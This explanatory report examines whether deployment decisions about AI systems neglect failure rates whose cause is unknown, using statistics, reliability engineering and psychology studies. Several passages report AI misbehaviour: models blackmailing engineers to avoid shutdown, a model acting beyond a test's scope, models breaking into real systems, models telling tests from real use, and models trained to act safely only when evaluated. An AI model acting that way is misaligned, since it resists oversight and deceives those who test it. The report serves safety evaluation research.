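# Neglect of unexplained failure rates in deployment decisions about AI systems

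## What is an unexplained failure rate, and what would it mean to neglect one?

Developers test artificial intelligence (AI) systems before release and monitor them afterwards, and both turn up failures such as invented facts, deleted files and bad medical advice. Engineers can often count these failures, but explaining them is harder. A modern AI model's behaviour comes from training, in which a program adjusts billions of numbers until the model's outputs improve, rather than from code that someone wrote line by line. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, concludes that even developers often find it difficult to predict how and why general-purpose models behave as they do.

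A failure rate is unexplained when a team knows how often a system goes wrong but not why. Someone must still decide whether to release the system, and it is an open question whether people making that decision give such a rate the weight it deserves. They may discount it because its cause is unknown, and they may give too much weight to other failures because those have a good causal story.

### Counting failures

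A developer runs a hypothetical coding agent, an AI system that edits a programmer's files with little supervision, on 2,000 test tasks, and it deletes the wrong file in 6 of them. The failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of runs in which one could have occurred. Here that is 6/2,000, or 0.3%. Without the denominator, 2,000, nobody can tell whether six deletions is many. Choosing the denominator takes some care. If the agent had no permission to delete anything in 500 of the tasks, only 1,500 runs could have had this failure, and the rate is 0.4%.

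Some published failure counts include the total number of runs. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found Claude Mythos 5 taking actions beyond the scope of a cybersecurity test. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), by Anthropic, which makes the model, reports that this happened in 9 of 43 runs, about 21%.

The 2,000 runs of the coding agent are an evaluation, meaning a repeatable test that yields a score or a failure rate. In red teaming, people or programs deliberately try to provoke failures. A red-teamer who gets the agent to delete a file after a week of trying has shown that the failure is possible, but not how often it would happen to an ordinary customer, because the red-teamer chose attempts that seemed likely to cause trouble.

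An incident is an event in real use in which an AI system caused, or nearly caused, harm. For example, a customer might lose a week's work, or recover it from a backup just in time. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) uses "incident" more narrowly, for actual harm only, and calls potential harm a "hazard". Its definition, reproduced on the blog beSpacific, covers direct and indirect harm, including injury, disrupted infrastructure, violated rights and damaged property. Public reports of incidents usually lack a denominator, because outsiders rarely know how many times customers used the system without trouble. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that, for most risks, systematic data on the frequency and severity of AI harms remains limited.

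A deployment decision is a decision to release, widen, restrict, roll back or withdraw a system. A developer who gives the coding agent to 1% of customers in March and to everyone in April has made two deployment decisions. Residual risk is the risk that remains after corrections and that the decision maker knowingly accepts. A company that never looked at the six deletions faces the same danger but has not knowingly accepted it.

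### Trigger, mechanism and fix

"Nobody knows why" can mean different things. A team may not know what triggers a failure, what inside the system produces it, or whether a proposed fix works.

The engineers might find that all six deletions by the coding agent happened in projects containing two files with the same name. They would then know a trigger but might still have no idea of the mechanism. Perhaps the model loses track of which folder it is in, or perhaps its training rewarded tidying up. They might also find a fix without knowing the trigger or the mechanism. If they require the agent to ask permission before every deletion and the wrong deletions stop, the fix works whatever the cause was. Knowing one of these three things reveals little about the other two. Duplicate file names may be one trigger among several, and a team that guards only against duplicates would still see wrong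 deletions from the other triggers once the agent is in use.

The best-documented example comes from experiments in which AI models, facing fictional dilemmas, blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that one model, Claude Opus 4, did so up to 96% of the time. The researchers knew what triggered the behaviour, because they had built the scenario, but not where in training it came from. Either the later stages of training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, or the model had acquired it in pre-training, the initial stage in which it learns from a very large body of text, and later training had failed to discourage it. To test this, they ran a scaled-down version of the later training on a smaller model. The rate of misbehaviour fell only slightly and soon levelled off, and they now think pre-training is largely responsible. This explains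 where in training the behaviour arose, but not which computations inside the model produce it.

Training the model on examples of good behaviour in situations that closely resembled the test reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the researchers rewrote the same examples so that the model also deliberated about its values, the rate fell to 3%. But a low rate on the test did not guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on artificial scenarios of this kind, almost never blackmailed, yet it still misbehaved more often than later models in situations far from its training. Anthropic does not fully understand why its more successful methods work so well, and hopes for further research into the question.

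A mechanistic story, meaning an account of the steps by which a failure came about, can also arrive early and be wrong. Anthropic revised its first public account of several cybersecurity tests in which its models had broken into real systems, because that account had leaned too heavily on the models' own statements that they believed everything was a simulation. Anthropic knew that a misconfiguration had made the break-ins possible by leaving the test environments connected to the internet. But when it searched its training data for the source of one model's poor reasoning, it found no definitive root cause, although newer models reasoned this way less often.

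Researchers may not be able to close the gap at the level of mechanism soon. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research that tries to reverse-engineer models, warns that even a carefully verified explanation may not be the true and complete one, because several competing explanations can fit all the observations. Two leading teams have moved away from full reverse-engineering as their main goal: Google DeepMind's (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*) and Anthropic's (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Lindsey adds that the need for root-cause analysis of particular misbehaviour is growing. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, is much more hopeful, and argues as a working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most individual neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Even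 if that is right, understanding most neurons is not enough to explain why 6 runs in 2,000 went wrong, and developers will often have to decide whether to deploy a system before they have that explanation.

### How evidence reaches a release decision

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published after the company withdrew an overly flattering version of its model GPT-4o, gives an unusually full account of the stages of review. A candidate model goes through offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. The six deletions would show up here, along with the total number of trials. Experienced staff also spend time talking to the model, but they form impressions of it without measuring a failure rate.

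The model must pass safety evaluations before launch. For the most advanced models, these include tests for severe dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and red teaming by people inside and outside the company. If the model passes, the company gives it to a small number of users in an A/B test and compares their ratings and habits with those of people using the existing version. After release, the company monitors use and feedback.

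A failure rate can go through all of this without affecting the outcome. In 2025 the evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for hallucination (fluent falsehood) and deception, but used those tests "more to track overall progress rather than block a launch directly". It promised to change this. By September 2026 OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra described an evaluation of alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend) that could block even internal use. Under the earlier arrangement, a hallucination rate had little influence on a launch because of its category, and finding its cause would not obviously have given it more, so this could be mistaken for neglect of a rate because it was unexplained.

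### Two claims

The hypothesis combines two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The underweighting claim is that decision makers give a failure rate without a causal story less weight than the evidence warrants. This report calls that underweighting "neglect". The overweighting claim is that they give a failure with a causal story, confirmed or not, more weight than the evidence warrants.

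Suppose two groups of reviewers receive the same report on the coding agent, listing 6 deletions in 2,000 runs and an estimate of the harm. One group also reads that duplicate file names confuse the agent. If the group without this explanation is more willing to approve the release, that would fit the hypothesis but would not show which group is mistaken. Both could be right, because reviewers who know about duplicate names can ask how many customers have them, and may rightly raise or lower their estimate of the danger. A fair test would need either an explanation that adds nothing to the forecast or a later record of what happened in use to compare both groups' judgments against.

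The strongest evidence outside the laboratory that teams underweight unexplained failure rates would be records of teams that set aside a well-measured rate, citing the unknown cause, and then saw the failure recur at about that rate among customers. Teams that restrict a system because of the rate alone, or that treat an unknown cause as a reason for extra caution, would be evidence against the claim. Evidence that teams overweight explained failures would be a release delayed by a rare failure with a neat explanation while a more common, equally harmful, unexplained one is left for later. We would still need to rule out that the team chose the explained failure because it was easier to fix, as explained failures often are, since fixing the easier problem first can be sensible.

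The drama of a result also makes it harder to tell whether a causal explanation influenced policymakers. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment-science team, who told the writer Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the blackmail exercise was meant to produce "results that are visceral enough to land with people", policymakers above all. At least one researcher, then, expected a vivid case to persuade people when drier evidence had not. But the blackmail result was vivid before anyone had traced its origin, and its rate was very high, at 96%. If it moved policymakers, the drama or the rate could have been enough without a causal explanation.

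### Discounts and inattention

It can be reasonable to discount some failures. If the developer rereads the six transcripts and finds that the grading program made a mistake in two of them, the rate drops to 4 in 2,000. That discount is justified because it has a stated reason that anyone can check. Dropping all six because no engineer could work out what had happened would be neglect.

Cases are harder when a team doubts that a test resembles real use. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) points out that a randomised trial can provide strong evidence of an AI system's effect without fully explaining how the model works internally, but that anyone who applies the result to a new setting must account for the relevant differences. Much the same seems true of failure rates. The 0.3% rate still holds under the conditions of the test even if nobody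 knows the mechanism, though it is less certain elsewhere. The rate in real use could be higher or lower, so a team that only ever uses this uncertainty to lower the figure is probably not justified in doing so.

Neglect also differs from ordinary inattention, in which a team overlooks failures of every kind. *In-IDE Toolkit for Developers of AI-Based Features* (2026) reports interviews with eight engineers who build AI applications. Those without a background in machine learning often skipped evaluation before release, checked a prototype by hand, and relied on user feedback afterwards. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) found that few of the developers interviewed treated understanding failure risks as an initial step. These are problems, but a team that measures nothing cannot favour explained failures over unexplained ones.

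Decision makers can insist on understanding without neglecting an unexplained failure rate. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) assert that nobody can make a well-justified decision about whether to deploy an advanced system without sufficient understanding. They ask decision makers to understand the decision and how they have framed it, the system in its setting, and the argument that the system is safe. Their method has decision makers write down what they do not understand and whether it matters, so an unexplained deletion rate would have to be recorded. The researchers tried the method on two scenarios, one of them about a fictional robotics company, but have not yet given real decision makers the tests it calls for.

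If a developer must understand a failure before releasing a system, an unexplained failure is an obstacle to release, but it becomes an excuse to wait if a regulator must understand it before intervening. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) worry about regulators waiting in this way. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, they argue that too high a standard of evidence for regulatory action can lead to systematic neglect of certain risks, and they point to the debates over tobacco and fossil fuels, in which calls for more evidence served to delay action.

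There is also no official standard for how much weight a failure rate deserves. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems statistically, notes that no major jurisdiction has publicly set acceptable failure rates for high-risk AI, whereas aviation has a standard of one in a billion. Anyone who claims that a developer gave too little weight to a 0.3% failure rate must therefore also argue for how much weight it deserved.

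### The missing experiment

As of December 2026, no known study tests either claim directly on AI safety staff or regulators. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026) covers similar decisions. It surveyed practitioners about AI projects that their organisations had abandoned and projects that had continued although the respondent thought they should have stopped. It looked for general factors behind those choices and did not set out to compare explained failures with unexplained ones. *Confirmation bias* (2025) examines how non-specialists judge the output of an untrusted model, but it focuses on the influence of their prior beliefs and their deference to the machine.

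The nearest thing to a test of the overweighting claim is the central assumption of *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026), that a well-formed but wrong narrative misleads the operator who reads it. The paper studies language models that explain what automated agents are doing, in a setting drawn from electricity supply. It acknowledges that much of its argument depends on this assumption, and that it ran no study with human operators.

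## How much should a failure rate count when its cause is unknown?

To decide how much weight a failure rate deserves, risk analysts usually start from expected harm:

expected harm = failure rate × number of uses × severity of one failure

The cause of a failure does not appear in this formula. A customer who loses a file loses the same two hours of work whether or not an engineer can explain why. Knowing the cause can change the answer only by changing one of the three quantities. For example, it might show that the rate will be different in real use, or that a fix will lower it. So a team that wants to give an unexplained failure less weight should be able to say which quantity is smaller than it looks.

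### A worked example

The hypothetical coding agent deletes the wrong file in 6 of its 2,000 test runs, and nobody knows why. In 2 other runs, it overwrites a file with an out-of-date copy. The engineers have traced both overwrites to a copy the agent keeps in memory during sessions longer than an hour, and have written a fix they expect to remove 80% of such failures. Customers will then use the agent a million times, under conditions like those in the test.

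| Failure | Rate | Expected failures in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong deletions, cause unknown (6 in 2,000) | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| Wrong deletions, if 40% were grading errors | 0.18% | 1,800 |
| Overwrites, before the fix (2 in 2,000) | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| Overwrites, after the fix | 0.02% | 200 |

If customers lose two hours for each lost file, they lose about 6,000 hours to the deletions and about 400 to the remaining overwrites. An overwrite would have to do 15 times as much damage as a deletion for the two problems to matter equally.

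The second row applies a justified discount for grading errors, and there are still nine times as many deletions as overwrites. But an audit of the grading has to cover both kinds of failure. A team that rereads only the transcripts it cannot explain will remove grading errors from only one of the two counts it is comparing.

Six failures is also a small number, so the true rate could differ from 0.3%. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.11% to 0.65%. At a true rate of 0.11%, 2,000 runs would produce six or more deletions only 2.5% of the time, and at 0.65% they would produce six or fewer only 2.5% of the time. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applies this type of interval to harmful outputs of language models. It notes that the lower limit often stays at zero until researchers have drawn very many samples, so a lower limit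 of zero is weak evidence that a model is safe.

In a million uses, the agent might delete between 1,100 and 6,500 wrong files. If the 80% figure holds, the same method gives at most about 720 overwrites after the fix. The two problems would look about equal only if the team took the low end for deletions, the high end for overwrites and the full discount for grading errors. The interval for the deletion rate extends further above 0.3% than below it, so uncertainty about the rate is not a reason to round it down.

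The interval assumes that the runs are independent. If the developer had run 200 tasks ten times each, and all six deletions had come from one task, the evidence would be closer to one bad task in 200, and the team should be much less sure of the rate.

The engineers may still be right to fix the overwrites first, since that prevents 800 failures for a known amount of effort. But when the team then decides whether to release the agent, the expected number of failures has fallen from 4,000 to 3,200, and nearly all of the remaining failures are deletions.

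### What a clean retest shows

Suppose the engineers install the fix, repeat the 2,000 tests and see no overwrites. That would not be enough to show that the problem is solved. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which stays above 5% for any p below about 3/n. This gives the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/n after n runs with no failures. For 2,000 runs the bound is 0.15%, which is higher than the 0.1% that the team measured before the fix.

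If the fix did nothing, the retest would come out clean 13.5% of the time. If it removed 80% of overwrites, as the team hopes, the retest would come out clean 67% of the time. A clean result is therefore about five times as likely with a working fix as with a useless one, and a team that initially thought the two equally likely should now put the probability that the fix works at about 83%. That is useful evidence, but a team might want more before telling customers that their files are safe. To bound the rate at 0.02% by testing alone, it would need 15,000 clean runs, and a fix that had lowered the rate to exactly 0.02% would pass that test only 5% of the time.

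Much of the team's confidence in the fix therefore has to come from understanding the mechanism. The engineers can watch the agent reuse the old copy and the repaired version fetch a new one. In this case a causal explanation deserves substantial weight, because the failure is too rare for a short retest to provide much evidence about whether the fix worked.

It is easier to check whether an unexplained failure has become rarer if it was common to begin with. Suppose the developer retrains the model for some other reason and then sees no wrong deletions in 2,000 runs. If the rate were still 0.3%, this would happen only about once in 400 times. The team would have good evidence that wrong deletions had become rarer in the test, without knowing why they ever occurred.

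Statisticians have long warned against assuming there is no risk because no failures have been observed. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand as the classic discussion. It also cites reliability engineering research which finds that an estimate of zero for failures not yet observed is inadequate for a risk-averse decision maker.

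Some standard methods produce that estimate. The textbook interval, which relies on the central limit theorem, shrinks to zero width as the observed rate approaches zero, and *Position: Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* (2025) recommends other intervals for small tests. The bootstrap, which measures uncertainty by resampling the data, has a similar problem because a test with no failures has none to resample. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) points out that the exact method still gives an upper limit of 1 − 0.025^(1/n) when no failures occur in n runs, which is 0.18% for 2,000 runs. The rule of three gives a slightly lower figure because it puts the whole 5% chance of error on the upper side.

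### What else a mechanism can add

Knowing the trigger lets engineers test a fix with fewer runs. About 40 of the agent's 2,000 runs lasted more than an hour, and two of those ended in an overwrite, a rate of roughly 5%. The engineers can now test the fix on 200 long sessions. If the fix did nothing, they would expect about ten overwrites, and the chance of seeing none would be less than 1 in 20,000. If they do see none, the rule of three bounds the rate in long sessions at 1.5%. Since only one run in 50 is that long, this bounds the overall rate at 0.03%, which would take 10,000 clean runs to establish with ordinary testing. The bound on the overall rate holds only if long sessions are the sole trigger.

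A mechanism also helps the team predict what will happen under new conditions. If one customer session in five lasts more than an hour, ten times the share in the test, the team should expect 10,000 overwrites in a million uses before the fix and 2,000 after it. That is more than the 1,800 deletions left after the grading audit, so here the explained failure should get more attention, even though it was rarer in the test. The team cannot make a similar correction for the deletions, so their measured rate remains the best starting point.

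Third, knowing the mechanism can show whether failures cluster and whether someone can provoke them. Three thousand deletions in a million uses are a nuisance if they are spread across many customers, but could be a disaster if they all hit one hospital's records, because backups and staff that can handle one lost file may not cope with hundreds. If an attacker learns how to trigger a deletion, the rate in ordinary use no longer reliably indicates the danger. A team that does not know the mechanism cannot rule out either problem, so it may have to work with a range for severity as well as for the rate, and it has no obvious reason to choose the bottom of the range.

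### How reliability engineers credit fixes

Engineers who build military equipment have a standard way to count partly solved problems, called the fix effectiveness factor. *MIL-HDBK-189C*, a 2011 US Department of Defense handbook, defines it as the fraction by which a corrective action reduces the rate of one type of failure. The 80% in the example is such a factor. In the past programmes for which the handbook gives figures, the factor averaged 0.70 and ranged from 0.55 to 0.85, though software fixes may do better, according to a footnote. At 0.55, the agent would still overwrite 450 files in a million uses.

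The handbook sorts types of failure by whether anyone will correct them, regardless of whether anyone understands them. A type that nobody will correct keeps its full rate. If every planned fix goes in, the remaining failure rate is the initial rate multiplied by (1 − M × d), where M is the share of the initial rate that comes from failures the team will correct and d is the average effectiveness of the fixes. For the coding agent, M is only 0.25, because the overwrites account for 0.1 of the total 0.4 percentage points. With d at 0.8, the total falls from 0.4% to 0.32%. According to the handbook, M typically needs to be at least 0.90 in later testing for a development programme to succeed. The coding agent is far below that level, however good the overwrite fix is.

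Safety-critical software calls for more caution. In *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, Littlewood and Wright (1997) started from a real case, the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The target was no more than one failure in 1,000 demands, with 99% confidence. They calculated that a system about which nothing else is known must handle 4,602 demands in a row without failing. They then asked how long the next test should be if the system fails and the engineers repair it.

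Littlewood and Wright show that repeating the original test after a failure can be too lenient, even though it gives the system no credit for its earlier successes, because an early failure is evidence that the software is poor. Under one rule, the next test should run to 6,634 demands if the system fails on the first demand and 5,635 if it fails on the 1,000th, but only 2,033 if it fails on the last. They prefer a rule based on the chance that the system will get through a given number of future demands. This rule always makes the next test longer than the original, and one version requires 4,627 more demands even after a failure on demand 4,602.

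They give no credit in their calculation for the repair itself, even if it is perfect. Nobody knows how much the repaired fault contributed to the overall failure rate, and the little evidence they had suggested that the contributions of individual faults vary by several orders of magnitude and can be very small. Their model also leaves out the possibility that a repair introduces a worse fault. A repair can also miss the cause altogether, as happened when the maker of the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine redesigned a microswitch.

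If the team follows Littlewood and Wright and gives the overwrite fix no credit, it should still plan for 1,000 overwrites in a million uses. Using the military average instead would lower that estimate to 300. The estimate for deletions is 3,000 either way.

The nuclear regulator in this case also refused to accept software with a known fault, whatever the statistics. A system with one failure in 6,636 demands would have met the statistical target without repair. This rule gives an explained failure more weight than its rate warrants, and Littlewood and Wright think that is reasonable for a safety-critical system. The rule would be at least as strict about an unexplained failure. The coding agent could not begin its second test, because nobody has found a fault to remove.

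### Does a causal claim need a mechanism?

Philosophers of medicine have argued about whether statistics can establish a cause without evidence of a mechanism. Federica Russo and Jon Williamson proposed in 2007 that they normally cannot. In *Establishing causal claims in medicine*, Williamson (2019) restates the thesis as a requirement to establish both that the supposed cause and effect are appropriately correlated and that some mechanism can account for the correlation. The thesis does not require knowing the mechanism's details.

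The main argument for the thesis is that a correlation can come from chance, bias, a hidden common factor or a difference in how researchers measure the two groups. Evidence about mechanisms helps to rule these out. When the International Agency for Research on Cancer reviewed mobile phones, two large studies had found a correlation between the heaviest use and certain cancers. The evidence for a mechanism was weak, and the agency judged chance or bias the most likely explanation, without ruling out a causal link. For aristolochic acid, a substance in some Chinese herbs, the evidence from human studies hardly changed between two reviews, but the evidence about mechanisms became strong, and the agency then accepted that the substance causes cancer.

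*Causality and Scientific Inquiry* (2026) gives a similar warning, citing the Seven Countries Study, in which Ancel Keys linked saturated fat to heart disease. According to the paper, Keys relied on a correlation to answer a question that required knowing the mechanism.

Critics answer that doctors have often accepted treatments before anyone knew how they worked. Jeremy Howick cites aspirin, general anaesthesia and deep brain stimulation. Smoking is perhaps the hardest case for the thesis, since Britain's Royal College of Physicians called it a cause of lung cancer in 1962, when the mechanism was plausible but not established. Williamson replies that enough good clinical studies can themselves show that a mechanism exists, if they exclude other explanations. This answers Howick's examples but makes the thesis less demanding than it first appears, because a team might then satisfy it with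 statistics alone. Williamson adds that studies very rarely meet these conditions. Later work, including *Evidential Pluralism in the Social Sciences*, extends the view to fields such as economics and law.

Even if the thesis is right, it gives a team little reason to discount the six deletions. "The agent deletes the wrong file in about 0.3% of runs like these" is a claim about frequency, not about causes. It does assume that the agent, and not the test equipment, deleted the files, but the team can usually settle that by checking a log of the agent's commands.

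The thesis bears much more directly on the claim that the fix will prevent overwrites, because that claim is causal. A clean retest of 2,000 runs is weak statistical evidence for it, so someone who takes Russo and Williamson seriously should want both the mechanism and more testing before giving the fix full credit. Howick collected cases in which doctors trusted a mechanism alone and were wrong. Williamson accepts these cases and counts them in favour of the thesis, since the thesis requires a correlation as well as a mechanism.

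Williamson also distinguishes establishing a cause from acting on a suspicion. It may be right to act before the evidence is complete if a precaution is easy to take or if inaction would do serious harm. On these grounds, a developer could require the agent to ask permission before each deletion, and could set an alarm for a rise in deletions without knowing what might cause one.

### Deployment without an explanation

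In a position paper, *The Open-Box Fallacy*, Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) apply similar thinking to the decision to deploy an AI system. They accept that evidence about a model's internal workings can make deployment safer, which they call the open-box principle. The fallacy, in their view, is to make such evidence the decisive condition for deployment. They would instead authorise a specific use of a model on the basis of what they call calibrated verification.

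Under this scheme, someone must define the system's use, check its outputs independently and monitor it after release. A named organisation must be accountable, people affected by a decision must be able to appeal, and the system must have a withdrawal procedure with triggers set in advance. Each of these six components scores 1 if it is present and well documented and 0 if not. The overall score is the lowest of the six, so a single 0 is enough to withhold authorisation.

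They first argue that general permission to use a model would be too crude, because its abilities are uneven. In a field experiment they cite, AI improved consultants' work on many tasks, but on one complex task outside its abilities, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to find a correct solution. They also argue that societies have long licensed surgeons without a theory of how a surgeon's brain makes decisions, relying on examinations, monitoring and the power to withdraw a licence.

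The surgeon comparison is helpful but incomplete. A surgeon's bad habit harms only that surgeon's patients, but every copy of a model can share the same unexplained fault, so a licensing mistake may do damage faster. The comparison also depends on monitoring that often does not exist for AI. Konrad and colleagues cite a review of 692 AI medical devices approved in the United States, which found that the documents for only 62 of them (9.0%) included a prospective study for monitoring after release.

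Some evidence suggests that understanding a failure does not always lead to a remedy. In one clinical setting, researchers found a gap of 53 percentage points between how well they could detect information about hazards inside a model and how well the model used it in its answers. This result covers one setting and one group of methods, so it does not show that explanations are generally useless, but it is a reason not to assume that a failure has been fixed once it has been explained.

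The scheme would allow the coding agent to be released with the deletions still unexplained, but it sets no maximum failure rate. An agent with all six components in place could delete 30 files in a million uses, or 3,000. Konrad and colleagues leave the institutions responsible for the deployment to judge how much residual risk is acceptable, and those institutions would still need the expected-harm calculation to do so.

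### The best case for requiring mechanisms

The argument for demanding a mechanism is strongest when tests might not reveal the danger. *Position: Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) focuses on claims of absence, such as that a model has no hidden objective. A developer can run a million tests without seeing any sign of one, but the rule of three applies only to conditions like those of the tests. If the model would act on the objective only in other circumstances, a million clean runs would not bound the risk. The paper argues that continuous monitoring after release does not solve this problem either.

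AI models may also be able to tell when someone is testing them. Konrad and colleagues cite an experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of real use. It scored 0.83, against 0.92 for humans, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained models to behave safely in evaluation and harmfully under conditions that signalled deployment. A failure rate from tests would be a poor guide to how such a model behaves in real use. Someone who could inspect its internal workings might find the harmful behaviour before customers encountered it.

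This seems right, though incomplete, and Konrad and colleagues concede much of it. They agree that internal inspection is plausibly the most direct way to detect deceptive objectives, and that such evidence is necessary where nothing else is reliable. The remaining dispute is over whether deployment should generally require this evidence, and whether current methods are good enough to support such a requirement.

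The position paper proposes that developers supply evidence that others can reproduce, such as comparisons of the model before and after training and the results of probes, which read information from a model's internal activity. It argues that researchers can already produce such evidence for narrow claims when a laboratory cooperates, but it calls the wider proposal "a hypothesis to test, not a guarantee". *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, similarly concludes that findings from interpretability research can suggest new tests of a safeguard but do not certify that a model is safe overall.

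Even at its strongest, this argument gives a reason to distrust unexplained good results, but no comparable reason to distrust unexplained bad ones. If the coding agent behaves better when it recognises a test, 0.3% probably underestimates how often it will delete customers' files, and the team should give the six deletions more weight than they had in the calculation.

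## Do people give less weight to failures without a known cause?

Psychologists have studied three related questions for about fifty years: whether people believe in a cause more readily when they can see how it works, whether they use background rates that seem unrelated to causes, and whether they assign enough probability to causes nobody has listed. They have found fairly consistently that people assign too little probability to unlisted causes. The evidence on the other two questions is mixed, and some of it suggests that people take unexplained events quite seriously. Participants in these experiments judged causes and probabilities rather than deciding whether to release anything, and some of the results bear on the coding agent's six unexplained deletions much more directly than others.

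### The search for a mechanism

When people try to explain an event, they mostly look for a mechanism. Older theories assumed that people rely on covariation, meaning how often two things occur together. Ahn, Kalish, Medin and Gelman (1995), in *The Role of Covariation Versus Mechanism Information in Causal Attribution*, tested this by asking people what they would need to know to find a cause. In an example from the study that Johnson and Ahn (2017) give in *Causal Mechanisms*, participants who learned that John had an accident on Route 7 usually asked whether he was drunk or whether the car had a mechanical problem. They were less interested in whether other people had accidents that night, which is a question about covariation.

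A statement about a mechanism can also imply a statistical pattern. If John does not know how to drive, he is more likely than most people to crash. The last of the four experiments in the 1995 study controlled for this. One group rated how strong a covariation such statements implied. A new group then read either the mechanism or a purely statistical statement of the same strength, such as that John is much more likely than other people to have an accident. Participants who read the mechanism were much more inclined to attribute the accident to John.

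This experiment is fairly good evidence for part of the overweighting claim, since the mechanism influenced participants more than an equally strong statistic did. But they were explaining one accident that had already happened, and a mechanism is more useful for that than a general accident rate. A team investigating a single file deleted by an agent is in much the same position. To estimate how many files the agent will delete next month, the team needs the rate, and the experiment did not test whether people neglect rates when making such predictions.

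Johnson and Ahn think that people may doubt even a well-conducted trial if they cannot imagine a mechanism. Their example is a 2002 trial in which duct tape removed warts in 85% of cases, against 60% for freezing. They expect people to find this result much more believable once they hear that the tape irritates the skin and so provokes an immune response. But a later double-blind trial in adults by Wenner and colleagues (2007) found no significant advantage for duct tape over a moleskin pad. In this case, doubting the first result for lack of a mechanism would have served people better than believing it because of the proposed one.

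### Statistics about implausible causes

In experiments published in 2000, Jonathan Fugelsang and Valerie Thompson found that people gave more weight to evidence that two things occurred together when there was a plausible mechanism linking them. Such evidence raised belief in a causal link more for severed brake lines and car accidents than for a flat tyre and a car that fails to start. In a 2003 study, they found that expectations based on the plausibility of a mechanism changed how much new data counted. When the expectations came from earlier statistics instead, participants seemed to simply add the old and new data together.

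Goedert, Ellefson and Rehder, in *Differences in the Weighting and Choice of Evidence*, looked more closely at which data people discount. In their first experiment, 166 students judged possible causes of skin rashes and car accidents from tables of frequencies. In one doctor's office, for example, 8 of the 10 children who had gone hiking developed a rash, compared with 1 of the 5 who had not. A common measure of covariation, called ΔP, is the difference between these two proportions:

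ΔP = 8/10 − 1/5 = 0.6

Some students judged plausible causes, such as severed brake lines for car accidents, and others judged implausible ones, such as leather seats. Across the first two experiments, participants who judged an implausible cause gave less weight to cases where the cause was present, whether or not the outcome followed, and gave no extra weight to the remaining cases. In two further experiments, participants could choose which cases to see, and those who judged an implausible cause more often checked whether the outcome also occurred without it.

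Some of this discounting is reasonable. Someone who is nearly certain that leather seats do not cause crashes should want a lot of data before changing their mind. Goedert and colleagues added prior beliefs of this kind to several mathematical models of rational causal learning, but neither these models nor the researchers' own theory predicted the full pattern of results. It is still unclear, then, how much of the discounting is a mistake.

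An implausible cause is also different from an unknown one. Nobody has proposed an implausible explanation for the six deletions, and their rate does not depend on one. The experiments would apply more directly if an engineer noticed that most of the deletions occurred in projects with names in capital letters. Colleagues might dismiss the pattern because they could not see how capital letters could cause deletions, and so miss a real trigger.

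Johnson and Ahn cite a 2004 study by Fugelsang and colleagues in which both scientists and laypeople were more likely to discount data that conflicted with a causal theory than data that agreed with it. An engineer with a good theory of why the agent is safe might likewise discount the six deletions because they contradict that theory, and might do so even if someone had found their cause.

### A good explanation and a believable cause

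In nineteenth-century Vienna, about 10% of women who gave birth in the First Clinic of the General Hospital died of puerperal fever, compared with less than 4% in the Second Clinic. Nobody knew why, but women begged for admission to the Second Clinic. The physician Ignaz Semmelweis eventually found that doctors were carrying material from autopsies into the First Clinic on their hands. *Explanations and Causal Judgments Are Differentially Sensitive to Covariation and Mechanism Information* (2022) uses this case to show that people can believe in a cause while finding the explanation unsatisfying. The women's pleas also show people giving great weight to an unexplained failure rate.

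The paper reports five experiments with 1,730 participants in total. Participants read about pairs of events with no obvious connection, such as raising twins and detecting an approaching tsunami early. They saw a table of survey data in which the two were unrelated, somewhat related or perfectly related. Some also read a description of a mechanism, in which parents of twins become good at noticing small differences, including subtle signs of a tsunami. One group then rated how strong the causal relationship was, and another rated how good an explanation it made, both from 1 to 9.

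In the first experiment, with 492 participants, the average rating of the explanation rose from 3.01 when the data showed almost no relationship to 6.43 when they showed a perfect one. Adding a full mechanism raised the rating from 4.61 to 5.29. These increases are not directly comparable, because the researchers varied the statistics over almost the widest possible range. But participants clearly did not ignore statistics that came without a mechanism.

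The researchers predicted that a mechanism would raise ratings of an explanation more than ratings of a cause. In the first experiment, the estimated increases were 0.94 points for explanations and 0.57 for causes, a difference that could have been due to chance. The researchers suspected that long practice at reading data tables had drawn attention to the statistics. In a second experiment, with 251 people and less practice, a full mechanism added 1.04 points to explanation ratings and 0.44 to cause ratings, a statistically significant difference. In a third, with 91 people, the increases were 2.07 and 1.37 points. In the experiments that varied the statistics, covariation affected judgments of cause more than judgments of explanation.

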